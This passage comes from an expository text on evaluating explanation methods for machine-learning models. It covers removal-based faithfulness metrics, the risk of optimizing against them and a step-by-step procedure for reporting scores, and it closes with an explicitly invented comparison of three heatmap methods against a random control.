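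One reading of this result is that it reveals a flaw in the metrics. A search can exploit any weakness in a test, including the model's reactions to unnatural text. Suppose a model gives a review a score of 0.9 for "negative", and deleting "the" leaves an ungrammatical sentence that scores 0.1. The search would choose "the" as a rationale, with a comprehensiveness of 0.8, even if replacing "the" with "a" did not change the score.

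The other reading is that the metric can be used as an objective to optimize. If comprehensiveness defines a good explanation, the explanation with the highest comprehensiveness is the best one, and there is little reason to prefer a method that ignores comprehensiveness. Zhou and Shah raise this point themselves.

The second reading is sound only if the evaluator has good reason to accept the perturbation operator as well as the claim. The word "the" is the correct answer for someone who wants to know which deletions would change the output most, but the wrong one for someone who wants the words that made the review seem negative. Because the search used the metric, a high score on it is also no longer independent evidence, so the evaluator needs to test the result with another operator or on a model with a known mechanism.

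Ordinary methods can also have this advantage to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues point out that LIME's calculation partly overlaps with their removal metrics, which may help explain its high scores on text. LIME also did well on their other metrics, so the overlap is probably not the only reason.

A dishonest developer could also alter the model instead of the explanation. Sarpong and Commey describe research by Slack and colleagues showing that a model can discriminate on realistic inputs while LIME and SHAP make it look harmless. This works because both methods query the model on unrealistic combinations of features, where the developer can make it behave differently. A removal metric that used similar unrealistic inputs could then give the misleading explanation a high faithfulness score.

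### A procedure for reporting scores

If three methods were equally good and 11 independent metrics ranked them at random, a given method would come first on at least one metric 99% of the time. Real metrics overlap, so the chance would be lower, but evaluators can rule out picking a favourable metric by fixing and recording their choices in advance:

1. State the claim that the explanation makes, such as "the model relied on these pixels" or "these numbers predict how the score will change".
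2. Name the exact output, and say whether it is a logit, a probability or a difference between classes.
3. Give the baseline and the reason for choosing it. For methods that use sampling, also give the number of samples and the random seeds.
4. Describe the perturbation operator and how much of the input it changes. If possible, repeat the test with a second operator.
5. Score random explanations of the same size with the same test.
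6. Use at least two families of metric, and explain which one fits the claim best.
7. Give intervals for the differences between methods, calculated on the same inputs. If the conclusion is about more than one model, repeat the test on several.
8. Show the result for every metric, including those that disagree.

Several of these steps draw on Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist of July 2026, which they offer as a proposal, not an accepted standard. It also includes the axioms the method satisfies, the result of a randomisation test, at least one stability score, and the failures most likely in the setting. However, it requires only one faithfulness metric and doesn't require a random control.

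One of their sample reports shows why a control is useful. It gives an infidelity of 0.012 for SHAP attributions of a credit-risk model whose output is the probability of default. An attribution of all zeros predicts no change, so its infidelity is the average squared change in the output. If the noise in the test typically moved the probability by 0.11, all zeros would also score 0.012. A reader can't tell from the sample report whether the SHAP attributions did better than all zeros.

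When two methods disagree even though they use the same output, features and baseline, Sarpong and Commey recommend estimating each method's approximation error by rerunning it with more computation. This could show, for example, that a disagreement between Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling came only from sampling error.

The following results are invented. A developer wants heatmaps that show which regions a photograph classifier relied on, and tests methods A, B and C on 500 photographs. The output is the probability of the predicted class, and the brackets contain 95% intervals.

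| Test | A | B | C | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap between removal orders, blurred pixels | 0.42 (0.39 to 0.45) | 0.40 (0.37 to 0.43) | 0.21 (0.18 to 0.24) | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) |
| Gap between removal orders, pixels from other photographs | 0.30 (0.27 to 0.33) | 0.38 (0.35 to 0.41) | 0.20 (0.17 to 0.23) | 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.02) |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.15 (0.11 to 0.19) | 0.34 (0.30 to 0.38) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) | 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.04) |
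| Absolute rank correlation after randomising the parameters | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

In the first line, all three methods beat the random heatmap, and A and B clearly beat C. The intervals for A and B overlap, but that doesn't show the two are tied, because both methods may score higher on the same photographs. The developer can account for this by averaging the difference between A and B on each photograph. If the average is 0.02, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.05, the test gives no basis for ranking A above B.

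Only the operator changes in the second line. B's score barely changes, but A's drops by more than a quarter and falls below B's. A may have scored well earlier partly because it chose regions where blurring disrupts the model. The developer could check this by looking at the photographs with the largest drops.

The order reverses in the third line because faithfulness correlation measures how well the heatmap's numbers predict the effect of removing random sets of pixels. C's numbers predict this best, even though its top-ranked pixels affect the model's output less than those of A and B.

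The fourth line is a warning about C, whose heatmaps stay similar when the network loses everything it learned. Before rejecting C, the developer should check whether dark pixels or a ranking by absolute values caused the high correlation. The random heatmap also passes this test, so low correlations are not evidence that A and B are faithful.

Averaging the ranks in the first three lines would give B 1.7, A 2.0 and C 2.3. This would put B first but hide that A and B were indistinguishable with one operator and that C was best at predicting the effects of removals. The developer could instead report that the evidence favours B for locating the regions the model relied on, because B was level with A under one operator and ahead under the other. The evidence favours C for predicting changes in the output, but the developer shouldn't recommend C until they can explain why it failed the randomisation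 test.
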